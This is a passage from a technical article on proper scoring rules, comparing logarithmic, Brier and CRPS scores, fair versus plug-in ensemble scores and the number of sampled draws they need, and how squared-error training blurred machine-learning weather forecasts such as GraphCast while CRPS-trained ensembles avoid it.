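The first part, H(Q) = S(Q, Q), is the entropy: the expected score of the target distribution itself, which no model can improve on. The second is the divergence, the extra cost of using P instead of Q. It is never negative, and for a strictly proper score it is zero only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel give the formulas for each score. In the film example, they produce these values:

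| Score | Entropy | Hedger's divergence | Committed model's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.69 | infinite | infinite |
| Brier | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| CRPS | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Squared error of the mean | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The hedger's zero in the last row is what it means for a score to be proper but not strictly proper.

For the logarithmic score, the entropy is Shannon's, −Σ Q(i) log Q(i), and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q(i) log(Q(i)/P(i)). For the Brier score, the entropy is 1 − Σ Q(i)² and the divergence is Σ (P(i) − Q(i))². For CRPS, the entropy is half the average distance between two viewers' ratings. The divergence is the squared gap between the model's probability of a rating at or below a threshold and the true probability, summed over all thresholds.

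The entropy is fixed only for a given prompt. If viewers under 30 all answer 2 and older viewers all answer 8, adding the viewer's age to the prompt reduces the entropy to zero. Without the age, a CRPS of 1.5 is the best possible for this film, but the same score would indicate a bad model for a film that everybody rates 7. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases.

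The evaluator sees outcomes but doesn't know Q, so can't calculate the entropy. Comparing two models on the same cases avoids this problem, because the entropy cancels when we subtract one expected score from the other. Lindgren recommends looking at the case-by-case differences between models' scores instead of the raw scores.

Meteorologists often report a skill score, which measures how much of the gap between a reference forecast's score and a perfect score a forecast closes. This can make a faithful sampler look weak. If the reference model gives equal probability to all eleven ratings, the sampler's skill is 13% by CRPS, 45% by the Brier score and 71% by the logarithmic score, although its distribution is exactly right. A skill of 100% would require knowing each viewer's answer in advance. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score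 is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

Divergences also differ in whether swapping the model and the target changes their value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the model always answers 2 and the audience is evenly split, but 0.69 if the audience always answers 2 and the model is evenly split. The CRPS divergence is 1.5 in both cases. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are essentially the only proper scores whose divergence is symmetric.

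Some familiar distances between distributions don't come from a proper scoring rule. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, total variation is one of them, so no proper score on individual answers has it as its divergence. Meister and colleagues could use it for their survey questions because they had the real distribution of answers.

### Local and distance-based scores

The same model is best under every strictly proper score. To see how these scores treat imperfect models, we can add one that picks uniformly at random among all eleven ratings and a near-miss model that answers 3 or 7 with equal probability.

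| Model | Logarithmic | Brier | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampler | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Any rating, evenly | 2.40 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
| Near-miss, 3 or 7 | infinite | 1.5 | 2 |
| Committed, always 2 | infinite | 1 | 3 |
| Hedger, always 5 | infinite | 2 | 3 |

The near-miss model scores better than the committed one under CRPS but worse under the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel warn about this kind of reversal. The last three models are equally bad under the logarithmic score.

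The logarithmic score is local, which means it depends only on the probability (or density) at the outcome that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the only differentiable proper score that is local. Gneiting and Raftery report a disagreement over whether locality is desirable. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for being close.

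For ratings, the atmospheric scientists have the better argument. If a viewer answers 8, a model that put all its probability on 7 was nearly right, unlike one that put it all on 2. The Brier score is 2 for both models and the logarithmic score is infinite for both, but CRPS is 1 for the first and 6 for the second. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to the scoringrules software package for computing scores, makes the same argument for ordered categories in general. Options with no order, such as film titles, may have no meaningful distance between them.

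The logarithmic score penalizes a model most heavily for giving zero probability to an outcome that can occur. Suppose 1% of viewers answer 10, and the rest divide evenly between 2 and 8. A model that answers only 2 or 8, with equal probability, has an infinite expected logarithmic score, but its divergence is 0.00015 by the Brier score and 0.00035 by CRPS. This strictness is valuable if the rare answer matters, for example because it is dangerous, but it also means that one surprising outcome can decide a whole comparison.

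Evaluators can keep the logarithmic score finite by giving every option in each model's distribution a little probability, but the size of the penalty then depends on how much they give. The hedger scores 7.0 if they spread 1% evenly over the eleven ratings and 9.3 if they spread 0.1%.

The continuous ranked logarithmic score is a compromise between the two approaches. It applies a logarithmic penalty at every threshold where CRPS applies a squared one. The penalty is infinite if the outcome falls outside the range of the model's answers, so the hedger and the near-miss model both get infinite penalties. A model that answers 1 or 9 gets a finite score, even though it gives no probability to 2 or 8.

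Gneiting and Raftery show how much the choice of score matters using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs were under-dispersed, with the typical error of their mean 1.55 times their typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of runs into a bell curve and looked for the common factor by which to multiply the curves' widths to get the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 under CRPS, 2.18 under a continuous version of the Brier score, and 2.41 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score gave the largest of these because it severely penalised cases where the five runs nearly agreed but were wrong. Under the improper linear score, the best factor was 0.05, which leaves almost no uncertainty in the forecast.

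CRPS grows with the scale of the answers, so a benchmark that averages it over different kinds of question gives more weight to those with larger scales. If a second question uses a scale from 0 to 100, and its audience splits between 20 and 80, the hedger trails the sampler by 15 points instead of 1.5. The second question counts ten times as much in the average, although the mistake is the same. The logarithmic and Brier scores, applied to the probabilities of the possible answers, don't change with the scale.

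No proper score can fully test how well a forecast predicts extreme outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, a forecast's divergence from the true distribution can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the forecast is wrong about how quickly the probability of extreme values falls.

*ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables, isn't tied to one application, so it reports several proper scores alongside ordinary point metrics. A benchmark with a specific purpose can report only the scores that suit it. For example, a studio that cares only about how far ratings rise above 7 can use a version of CRPS that first changes every rating below 7 to 7. The sampler then scores 0.25, while the hedger and the committed model each score 0.5. A model that answers 4 or 8 would also score 0.25, because this version changes both 2 and 4 to 7.

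## How many sampled answers does a proper score need?

An evaluator who can see only a model's sampled answers needs at least two per prompt to estimate a strictly proper score, whichever loss the evaluator chooses.

Take the audience in which 70% of viewers answer 2 and 30% answer 8. Under squared error, a fixed answer of 2 has an average loss of 10.8 and a fixed answer of 8 has one of 25.2. A model that answers 2 with probability p and 8 otherwise has an expected loss of

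10.8p + 25.2(1 − p).

This is a straight line in p, with its lowest point at p = 1, where the model always answers 2, not at the true proportion of 0.7. The same thing happens with any loss. If ℓ(x) is the average loss of the fixed answer x, the expected loss of one draw is Σ P(x) ℓ(x), which is linear in the model's probabilities. Because this is a weighted average, it can't be lower than the average loss of the best fixed answer.

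The problem therefore extends well beyond squared error. The evaluator could compare the draw with one viewer's rating, a thousand ratings or the exact target distribution, or ask a judge to mark it out of ten. Each choice changes ℓ(x), but the expected loss is still linear. Adding more films doesn't help either if the benchmark scores one draw per film and averages the results.

A one-draw loss can be proper without being strictly proper, but such losses are almost useless. The faithful sampler can be among the best only if the answers 2 and 8 have the same expected loss, and then every mixture of 2s and 8s ties with it. Ferro concludes in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* that such one-draw scores are trivial, since at most they rule out answers that can't occur. An evaluator who knew the target could use such a loss to penalize the hedger, because nobody answers 5, but it wouldn't penalize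 the committed model.

### Why two draws can be enough

With two independent draws, an evaluator can check whether the model gives the same rating twice. The faithful sampler does so with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while the committed model does so every time. The chance of a match depends on the squares of the model's rating probabilities, so a score that uses pairs of draws needn't be linear in those probabilities.

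Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner (2023) proved in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* that, for questions with a finite number of possible outcomes, a fixed number of draws can give an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of a divergence exactly when the divergence is a polynomial in the model's probabilities. The number of draws needed is the polynomial's degree, the largest number of probabilities multiplied together in any term.

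To see why nothing else works, suppose three draws come out as 2, 2 and 8. Their probability is P(2) × P(2) × P(8). The expected score is a weighted sum of products like this one, whatever score the evaluator gives to each possible set of three draws, so it is a polynomial of degree at most three.

Conversely, the evaluator can estimate any such product by counting. If 7 out of 10 draws are 2, the unbiased estimate of P(2)² is (7 × 6)/(10 × 9) = 0.467, the share of pairs of different draws in which both are 2. Squaring the observed share of 0.7 gives 0.49, which is too high on average because it also pairs each draw with itself, and those pairs always match.

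The squared distance between two distributions, Σ (P(i) − Q(i))², has degree two, so two draws are enough. The same sum with fourth powers needs four. CRPS and the energy score need two because they include the average distance between two draws. These minimums don't depend on the number of possible outcomes. Kimpara and colleagues point out that two draws from the model and two from the target would be enough even if the outcomes were all the sentences up to some fixed length.

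That result is about incentives, though, and an estimate can be right on average but too noisy to use. Kimpara and colleagues tested their estimates on pairs of distributions with 10,000 possible outcomes, whose frequencies followed power laws like those of words in a language. The average estimates came within about 10% of the true value only after roughly 92,000 samples.

### Why the logarithmic score needs an open-ended number of draws

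The expected logarithmic score, also called the cross-entropy, is −Σ Q(i) log P(i). A logarithm isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws can give an unbiased estimate of it.

Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, use a slot machine to explain the difficulty. A player who loses the first hundred bets can infer that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but can't tell whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to keep playing, but it greatly affects the logarithmic score, which gets 2.3 points worse with every tenfold drop in probability.

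The obvious estimate is minus the logarithm of the share of draws that match the outcome, which is infinite if no draw matches. Ten draws from the faithful sampler contain no 8 about 2.8% of the time, so even a perfect model has an infinite expected score under this method. Adding one to both the number of matches and the number of draws keeps the score finite but doesn't remove the bias. Van Opheusden and colleagues calculate that a single outcome with probability at most 1/(2K), where K is the number of draws, can shift a model's total by a point or more. Researchers often treat a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence for one model over another, so a few rare outcomes could reverse a comparison. More data makes this worse, because the total bias grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, while the random error grows only with its square root.

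The way round the theorem is to let the number of draws vary without an upper limit. If p is the model's probability for the observed outcome, then

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

A fixed number of draws can estimate only the first few of these terms. Kimpara and colleagues instead take the number of draws from a Poisson distribution, which occasionally gives very large numbers, so they can estimate every term without bias. In their experiments, however, the estimates were consistently too low. An unbiased estimator can behave this way if its average depends on rare, very large values that a small number of trials usually misses.

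Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend a simpler procedure, in which the evaluator keeps drawing until an answer matches the outcome. A match on the first draw scores 0, a match on the second scores 1, and a match on the fourth scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. The term 1/k is added when the first k draws all miss, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected score is exactly the series above. Each estimate's variance is at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however rare the outcome.

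The procedure takes 1/p draws on average. For the 70/30 sampler, that is 0.7 × (1/0.7) + 0.3 × (1/0.3) = 2 draws per viewer. In general, a faithful sampler needs as many draws on average as there are possible answers, which is practical for ratings but not for matching a paragraph word for word. If the model never gives the observed answer, the procedure never stops, and in that case the true score is also infinite.

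### Why one outcome is enough to rank models

Evaluators can often get as many draws as they like from a model but only one outcome for each prompt. A particular day's weather happens once, and each viewer rates the film once. Expanding the squared distance between the model and the target shows why this is enough for a comparison:

Σ P(i)² − 2 Σ P(i)Q(i) + Σ Q(i)².

The evaluator can estimate the first part from two draws, by checking whether they agree, and the middle part from one draw and one outcome. Only the last part needs two outcomes for the same prompt, and it is the same for every competitor because it doesn't involve the model. Replacing the last part with 1 gives the expected Brier score. Two draws and one outcome are therefore enough to estimate that score without bias, even for sampled text if the evaluator can decide when two answers count as the same.

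With one outcome per prompt, the benchmark still needs many prompts, and the evaluator can't tell how close a model is to the best possible score, which is 0.42 for this audience.

### What goes wrong when the draws stand in for the distribution

The simplest way to score several draws is to treat them as the model's whole distribution. If two draws are 2 and 8, the evaluator scores the model as if it had given each a probability of one half. This is called a plug-in score, and it usually favours models whose draws vary too little.

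Suppose a question has two possible outcomes, coded as 1 and 0. The true probability of 1 is q, the model answers 1 with probability p, and the evaluator uses the share of 1s among K draws as the model's forecast. The expected squared error of that forecast is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/K.

No model can change the first term, and the second is lowest when p = q. The third comes from the random variation in the share of 1s. A model can reduce it by moving p towards 0 or 1, and for small shifts away from q this gains more than the second term costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best probability for the model to use:

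p = (Kq − ½)/(K − 1).

If the result is below 0 the best choice is 0, and if it is above 1 the best choice is 1.

| True probability | Best with 2 draws | Best with 4 draws | Best with 10 draws | Best with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.247 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.096 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

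Ferro's calculations for a true probability of 0.25 agree with the formula. The best-scoring model uses a probability of 0 with two draws, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight. The problem doesn't appear when the audience is evenly split, because the formula then gives 0.5 for any number of draws above one.

The bias matters most for rare answers. If an answer has a true probability of 1%, the best-scoring model never gives it when the evaluator takes 50 draws or fewer. Even with 100 draws, the model gives it only half as often as it should. A benchmark meant to check whether a model reproduces minority opinions could therefore reward a model for leaving them out.

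The plug-in CRPS has the same fault. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model that scores best has, according to Ferro, a standard deviation of only 0.38 with two draws, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight.

Plug-in scores also improve when the evaluator takes more draws. *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) showed that the expected plug-in CRPS exceeds the true one by the average distance between two draws, divided by 2K. For a faithful sampler, this excess multiplies the expected score by 1 + 1/K. The expected squared error of an average of K draws is larger than its minimum by the same factor.

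This can reverse a ranking when models have different numbers of draws. In the 70/30 audience, the faithful sampler has a true CRPS of 1.26, but its expected plug-in score with two draws is 1.89. A model that answers 2 with probability 0.9 has a worse true CRPS of 1.50, but its plug-in score with ten draws is 1.55, so it appears much better than the sampler. Ferro and colleagues give formulas that convert a score from one number of draws to another, so evaluators can compare two systems as if they had the same number. The general formulas require at least two draws because a single draw gives no information about spread.

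### Fair scores

Ferro calls a score for a set of draws fair if its expected value, over both the draws and the outcome, is best when the model's distribution equals the target. For CRPS, the plug-in version is

(1/K) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where y is the outcome, x₁ to x_K are the draws, and the second sum runs over all pairs of draws. The fair version changes one number:

(1/K) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2K(K − 1))) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

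K of the K² pairs in the second sum match a draw with itself, so their distance is zero. Dividing by K² includes these zeros in the average, so the score rewards spread too little. Dividing by K(K − 1) averages only over pairs of different draws. The same change works for the energy score, and scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* gives fair versions of kernel scores in general.

We can check the correction on the 70/30 audience with two draws. There are only a few possible scores:

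| The two draws | Viewer answers 2 | Viewer answers 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 and 8, plug-in score | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 8, fair score | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 8 | 6 | 0 |

Under the fair score, a model loses points only when both draws are the same and both are wrong. If it answers 2 with probability p, both draws are 2 with probability p², and 30% of viewers then answer 8. Both draws are 8 with probability (1 − p)², and 70% of viewers then answer 2. The expected score is

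6 × [0.3p² + 0.7(1 − p)²].

The derivative is zero when 0.3p = 0.7(1 − p), so the best value is p = 0.7, the true proportion. The plug-in score adds 1.5 points whenever the two draws differ, which moves the best value to 0.9:

| Model's probability of answering 2 | Plug-in CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.80 |

With two draws, the plug-in score ranks even the committed model above the faithful sampler.

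The fair score gives a 2 and an 8 the same perfect zero as two correct answers. Ferro shows that fair scores for yes-or-no questions must have this feature, so nine right draws out of ten must score the same as ten out of ten. Otherwise, when an event is rare, a model could avoid the occasional wrong draw and improve its expected score by never predicting the event.

Fair scores rely on the answers being independent random draws. A model that always returned one 2 and one 8 would score zero every time. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, found that the fair CRPS can reward too much spread when software adjusts the members of a weather ensemble jointly. No score can make a forecaster who can choose the values prefer random ones, because some fixed set of values always scores at least as well.

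### A corrected logarithmic score for bell curves

Weather forecasters often summarise an ensemble by fitting a bell curve with the mean and variance of the draws. They can then compute a logarithmic score even if no draw matches the outcome exactly. Assuming a shape also avoids the polynomial theorem's restriction, because the mean and variance then determine the whole distribution.

The plug-in version of this score is also biased. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, found that when the outcomes and five draws come from the same bell curve, the expected score is over half a point worse than the true curve's, a difference of almost 40%. The score divides by the estimated variance and takes its logarithm, and both results are biased even though the estimate itself is right on average.

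Their corrected score, for K draws with mean x̄ and variance s², is

½ log 2π + ½ log s² + ½ × (K − 3)/(K − 1) × (x̄ − y)²/s² − ½ [ψ((K − 1)/2) − log((K − 1)/2) + 1/K],

where ψ is the digamma function, which standard statistical software can compute. The first three terms are the usual logarithmic score, except that the factor (K − 3)/(K − 1) shrinks the penalty for missing the outcome. The part in square brackets corrects the remaining bias. The formula needs at least four draws, because with fewer the expected penalty is infinite or undefined.

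Without the correction, this score errs in the opposite direction from CRPS. Five draws sometimes land close together by chance, and the fitted curve is then so narrow that an ordinary outcome gets a terrible score. A model can protect itself by spreading its draws too widely. For outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, these are the standard deviations that give a model the best expected plug-in scores:

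| Number of draws | Plug-in CRPS | Plug-in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

A developer who tuned a model's spread on five draws would therefore make it too narrow with one proper score and too wide with the other. With 50 draws, both spreads would be nearly right. The corrected logarithmic score is exactly fair only for draws from a bell curve, whereas the fair CRPS is fair for any distribution. Siegert and colleagues tested skewed, heavy-tailed and two-peaked distributions and found that their corrected score was still considerably less biased than the plug-in score.

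### When should an evaluator correct the score?

A fair score estimates how good the model's underlying distribution is, while a plug-in score measures how good a forecast is when it consists only of the sampled draws.

The case for scoring the underlying distribution is strongest when the number of draws is an arbitrary feature of the test. Siegert and colleagues name three such situations: a developer tries out a new system with few draws to save computing time, an evaluator compares systems with different numbers of draws, or a researcher uses the score to tune a model. If a tuning score has this bias, the best settings depend on the number of draws, so the researcher would have to retune the model whenever that number changed.

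They illustrate the second situation with forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1981 to 2010. One ensemble came from a physical climate model, and the other consisted of temperatures drawn at random from other summers. Under the plug-in logarithmic score, 29 past summers scored better than ten runs of the physical model, but under the corrected score the physical model scored better at every ensemble size. Current weather research often follows this reasoning. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026), for example, reports fair versions of its CRPS, energy and Brier scores, and of the error of the ensemble mean, so that readers can compare results across ensemble sizes.

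The argument against a correction is that users who only ever receive ten draws never see the underlying distribution and can't benefit from an infinitely large ensemble. scoringrules uses plug-in scores by default because people generally have to make decisions with only the draws they have. Siegert and colleagues agree that a correction is wrong if a service always builds its probability forecast from the same number of draws and the evaluator wants to know how good that forecast is.

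For such a user, the plug-in score can correctly rank a distorted model above a faithful one. Suppose a studio looks at two draws and takes the share of 2s as the probability that a viewer will answer 2. If its losses follow CRPS, it loses less with the 90% model (1.77) than with the faithful sampler (1.89). The distortion makes up for the studio's crude use of two draws as a complete forecast.

That habit is questionable, because treating the draws as the whole distribution gives zero probability to any outcome above the highest draw, which forecasters rarely intend. It also makes random draws a poor choice. Ferro cites a proof that the best K values to submit under the plug-in CRPS are evenly spaced quantiles of the forecaster's distribution. For two values, these are the points with a quarter and three-quarters of the probability below them. In this audience they are 2 and 8, which score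 1.5 every time and beat two random draws from any model. If the studio can use only two numbers, the developer should choose them deliberately instead of distorting the sampler.

Ferro advises matching the score to how people will use the ensemble. A fair score is appropriate if they will treat its members as a random sample. If they will treat the observed proportions as probabilities, which Ferro considers usually mistaken, a proper score on those proportions is appropriate. For a language-model benchmark, the number of draws normally depends on the evaluator's budget, so the fair score is the better default. A plug-in score makes sense if the product shows a fixed number of answers and users take them as the full range of possibilities. The evaluator can compute both scores from the same draws.

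The choice often makes little difference when competing models have the same number of draws. In Ferro's comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the correction lowered the CRPS from 51 to 49 millimetres a month for one system and from 42 to 39 for the other. The ranking stayed the same, and the standard errors, 8.8 and 6.5, were much larger than the corrections. The choice needs more care when there are few draws, when models have different numbers of draws, or when some answers are rare.

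Developers can also combine the two aims in training. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) adds the loss from decisions based on the samples to a fair energy score. The fair score pulls the model towards the true distribution. The decision term is biased by the expected difference in loss between acting on M samples and acting on the full distribution. The maximum a wrong distribution can gain from this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so the combined objective is approximately strictly proper when the model produces enough samples at each training step.

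## Have squared-error tests favoured smooth forecasts over realistic ones?

The clearest evidence comes from weather forecasting. The first machine-learning models to rival physics-based forecasts were trained to minimise squared error, and benchmarks ranked them mainly by root-mean-square error. These models produced maps that were too smooth.

Meteorologists call the cause the double penalty. Suppose a storm will raise the wind speed by 10 metres per second in one of four neighbouring areas, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong area is off by 10 in that area and by 10 where the storm hits, so its squared errors add up to 200. A forecast with no storm is off by 10 only where the storm hits, so its total is 100.

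| Forecast | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|
| Full storm in one area, chosen at random | 150 |
| No storm | 100 |
| Quarter-strength storm in all four areas | 75 |

The random storm is a faithful draw, and its error is exactly twice that of the blur, although weather like the blur never occurs.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a more general formula. Let ρ be the correlation between the forecast and the real weather, and let σ be the forecast's standard deviation, in units where the real weather has a standard deviation of 1. If both have an average of zero, the expected squared error is

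1 + σ² − 2ρσ,

which is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast has half the natural variation and an error of 0.75. A forecast with the full natural variation has an error of 1, the same as predicting the average everywhere. Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, especially many days ahead, so they fade from the forecast first.

Subich and colleagues observed this while training a coarse version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model. For temperature patterns about 400 kilometres across, the strength of the predicted pattern soon settled close to its correlation with the real one, as the formula implies. The model's developers had suggested in *GraphCast* (2022) that it learned to blur because it was minimising squared error. They added that the missing fine detail makes up little of the total variation, which helps explain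 why losing it barely changes an overall error measure.

A smooth forecast isn't necessarily a good substitute for the mean of many possible forecasts, even though it resembles one. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) describes a comparison in which Pangu-Weather, another model of this generation, produced blurry forecasts, but their pattern of smoothing didn't match that of the mean of a physics-based ensemble.

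Researchers in image restoration met the same conflict earlier. Blau and Michaeli showed in 2017 that, once a method reaches a certain limit, it can make reconstructions more accurate only by making them look less natural, and vice versa. A faithful draw has, on average, twice the squared error of the most accurate reconstruction. On the logarithmic decibel scale that engineers usually use to report image error, this is a difference of 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibels.

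### A loss that doesn't reward blurring

Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment department wanted to make a single forecast sharp without building an ensemble. They changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that weakening an uncertain feature no longer reduced it.

First, they break each weather map into waves of different lengths, much as one can break a sound into pitches. For each wavelength, let a be the strength of the forecast's waves, b the strength of the real ones, and c their coherence, which works like a correlation. The squared error at that wavelength is

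a² + b² − 2abc = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c).

On the right-hand side, the first term penalises waves of the wrong strength and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. The second term contains a, so a model can reduce the penalty for misplaced waves by making them weaker. The new loss replaces ab with whichever is larger, a² or b²:

(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c).

Suppose the real waves have strength 1 and the coherence is 0.5. Halving the forecast's strength from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ordinary squared error from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new loss from 1 to 1.25. Making the waves too strong also raises the new loss, so the new loss is lowest at the true strength, however low the coherence.

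Subich and colleagues then continued training the public version of GraphCast with this loss. They started with forecasts six hours ahead and gradually extended them to three days, using about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor. They tested the retrained model on weather from 2022. In the original model's five-day forecasts, waves about 1,250 kilometres long had lost a quarter of their energy. Subich and colleagues took this length as the model's effective resolution, the scale below which its weather stops being realistic, and estimated the retrained model's at about 160 kilometres.

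These two numbers measure different faults, so the ratio of almost eight between them isn't a like-for-like improvement. The retrained model showed little loss of energy at any scale, so Subich and colleagues instead used the length below which its long-range forecasts had too much energy. The change is still clear, and extra training doesn't explain it, because GraphCast still produced blurred forecasts after the same additional training with ordinary squared error.

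The retrained model also predicted storm strength better. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 kilometres of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Across tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022, the two versions had equivalent position errors, but the original underestimated intensity more as forecasts got longer. The retrained version was about as accurate on intensity as the weather analyses used to check it.

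To check whether the sharper maps contained meaningless noise, Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart, and scored each group as an ensemble. Five days ahead, the retrained model's CRPS for the pressure pattern about five kilometres up was 80.5, compared with 84.3 for the original. Extra training with ordinary squared error had already reduced it to 82.1, so more than half of the gain came from training longer. For wind at a lower level, the new loss gave no improvement (1.341 against 1.340). A version trained on absolute error scored 1.313 there, although it still blurred fine detail. More realistic maps therefore don't always come with better probabilities for each location.

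### Did GraphCast win only because it was smooth?

If squared error rewards blurring, GraphCast might have beaten physics-based models because of the choice of score. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, whereas physics-based models simulate the atmosphere and are not optimised for any particular score.

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, tested this by converting every model's single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. For each location, they paired past forecasts with the weather that followed. An algorithm then gave each forecast value a distribution of outcomes, with the only restriction that a higher forecast couldn't lead to a lower distribution. It chose the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, and this average is the model's potential CRPS.

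Potential CRPS depends on the order of a model's forecasts, not on their size. Halving every departure from the local average leaves it unchanged, so a model gains nothing by shrinking its forecasts this way. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues compared forecasters who had the same information but reported different features of the distribution. The root-mean-square error was 7.58 for those who reported the mean and 12.46 for those who reported the value that outcomes exceed 10% of the time, but both had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

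They then compared GraphCast with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using forecasts for 2020. When both models started from the same estimate of current conditions, GraphCast had the better potential CRPS for surface pressure, temperature and wind speed at all five forecast lengths, from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature. When the models started from different estimates, the temperature rankings involving HRES were less clear.

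Two further results make the measure more credible. On a benchmark from 2020, it still ranked the physics-based models well ahead of the early machine-learning ones, so it doesn't automatically favour learned models. The potential CRPS of HRES also closely matched the real CRPS of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Potential CRPS still leaves smooth forecasts with one advantage. A single realistic run contains random detail, which makes it a noisier predictor at any one location than the mean of many runs, and converting its values into probabilities can't remove that noise. A smooth forecast can therefore score better because it is more informative about each place, even though its map as a whole looks less like weather. Gneiting and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't test whether forecasts are physically consistent across places and times.

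### Ensembles scored by CRPS

Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids this imbalance, because both forecasts then include many possible outcomes. Machine-learning models have overtaken physics-based ones in these comparisons too. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) reports that GenCast, Google DeepMind's ensemble model, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and forecast length.

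GenCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather map over many small steps. Its training loss is also a squared error, but this doesn't make the final forecast blurry. At each step, the network estimates the average of the clean maps that could have produced the noisy one. When the noise is heavy, many maps are possible and their average is blurry. As the noise falls, fewer maps remain possible, so the average becomes sharp. Different starting noise leads to a different map.

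ECMWF has tried both diffusion and direct training on CRPS. Alexe, Lang and colleagues, in *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, report that both methods overcame the excessive smoothing of their earlier model, which was trained on squared error. ECMWF came to prefer CRPS training, partly because the CRPS-trained model needs one run of the network per forecast step instead of many and was more accurate in ECMWF's tests. It put that model into daily operation in July 2025.

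In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) run the network two or four times for each training example, starting from the same weather but with different random noise. They compare the runs with the real weather at each location, using a version of CRPS as the loss. This loss gives credit for differences between the runs, so runs that all produce the same blurred forecast get none.

Lang and colleagues changed the fair CRPS slightly because it gives a perfect score of zero when one run is badly wrong and all the others match the outcome exactly, as it did for the draws of 2 and 8. The low-precision arithmetic used to speed up training makes such exact matches more likely. They use 95% of the fair score plus 5% of the plug-in score and call the result "almost fair". If one of two runs is exactly right and the other is 100 degrees too hot, the pair now scores 1.25 instead of zero.

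The squared-error version of ECMWF's model lost fine detail between the first and tenth days of a forecast, while individual runs of the CRPS version showed no visible blurring. The CRPS version also outscored the physics-based ensemble for most variables and forecast lengths up to 15 days. *IRENE* (2026) uses the same almost-fair CRPS to train a model that predicts rainfall over Italy from radar images.

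Cheon's Sonny-ENS shows that this approach no longer needs a lot of computing power. The model trained for 2.7 days on one older graphics processor, first on root-mean-square error and then on the fair CRPS. On weather from 2022, it had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and forecast length. It also beat the operational version of GenCast on 69% of them. FGN, a CRPS-trained model that uses much more computing power, had an average CRPS 6.3% lower than that of Sonny-ENS.

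Some of Sonny-ENS's short-range advantage over the physics-based ensemble comes from the test conditions. Sonny-ENS starts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also serves as the truth in the test, while the physics-based ensemble starts from the data available at the time. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from ECMWF's operational data instead, its one-day CRPS rose by 9% to 14%. After day ten, the difference was below 1.5%.

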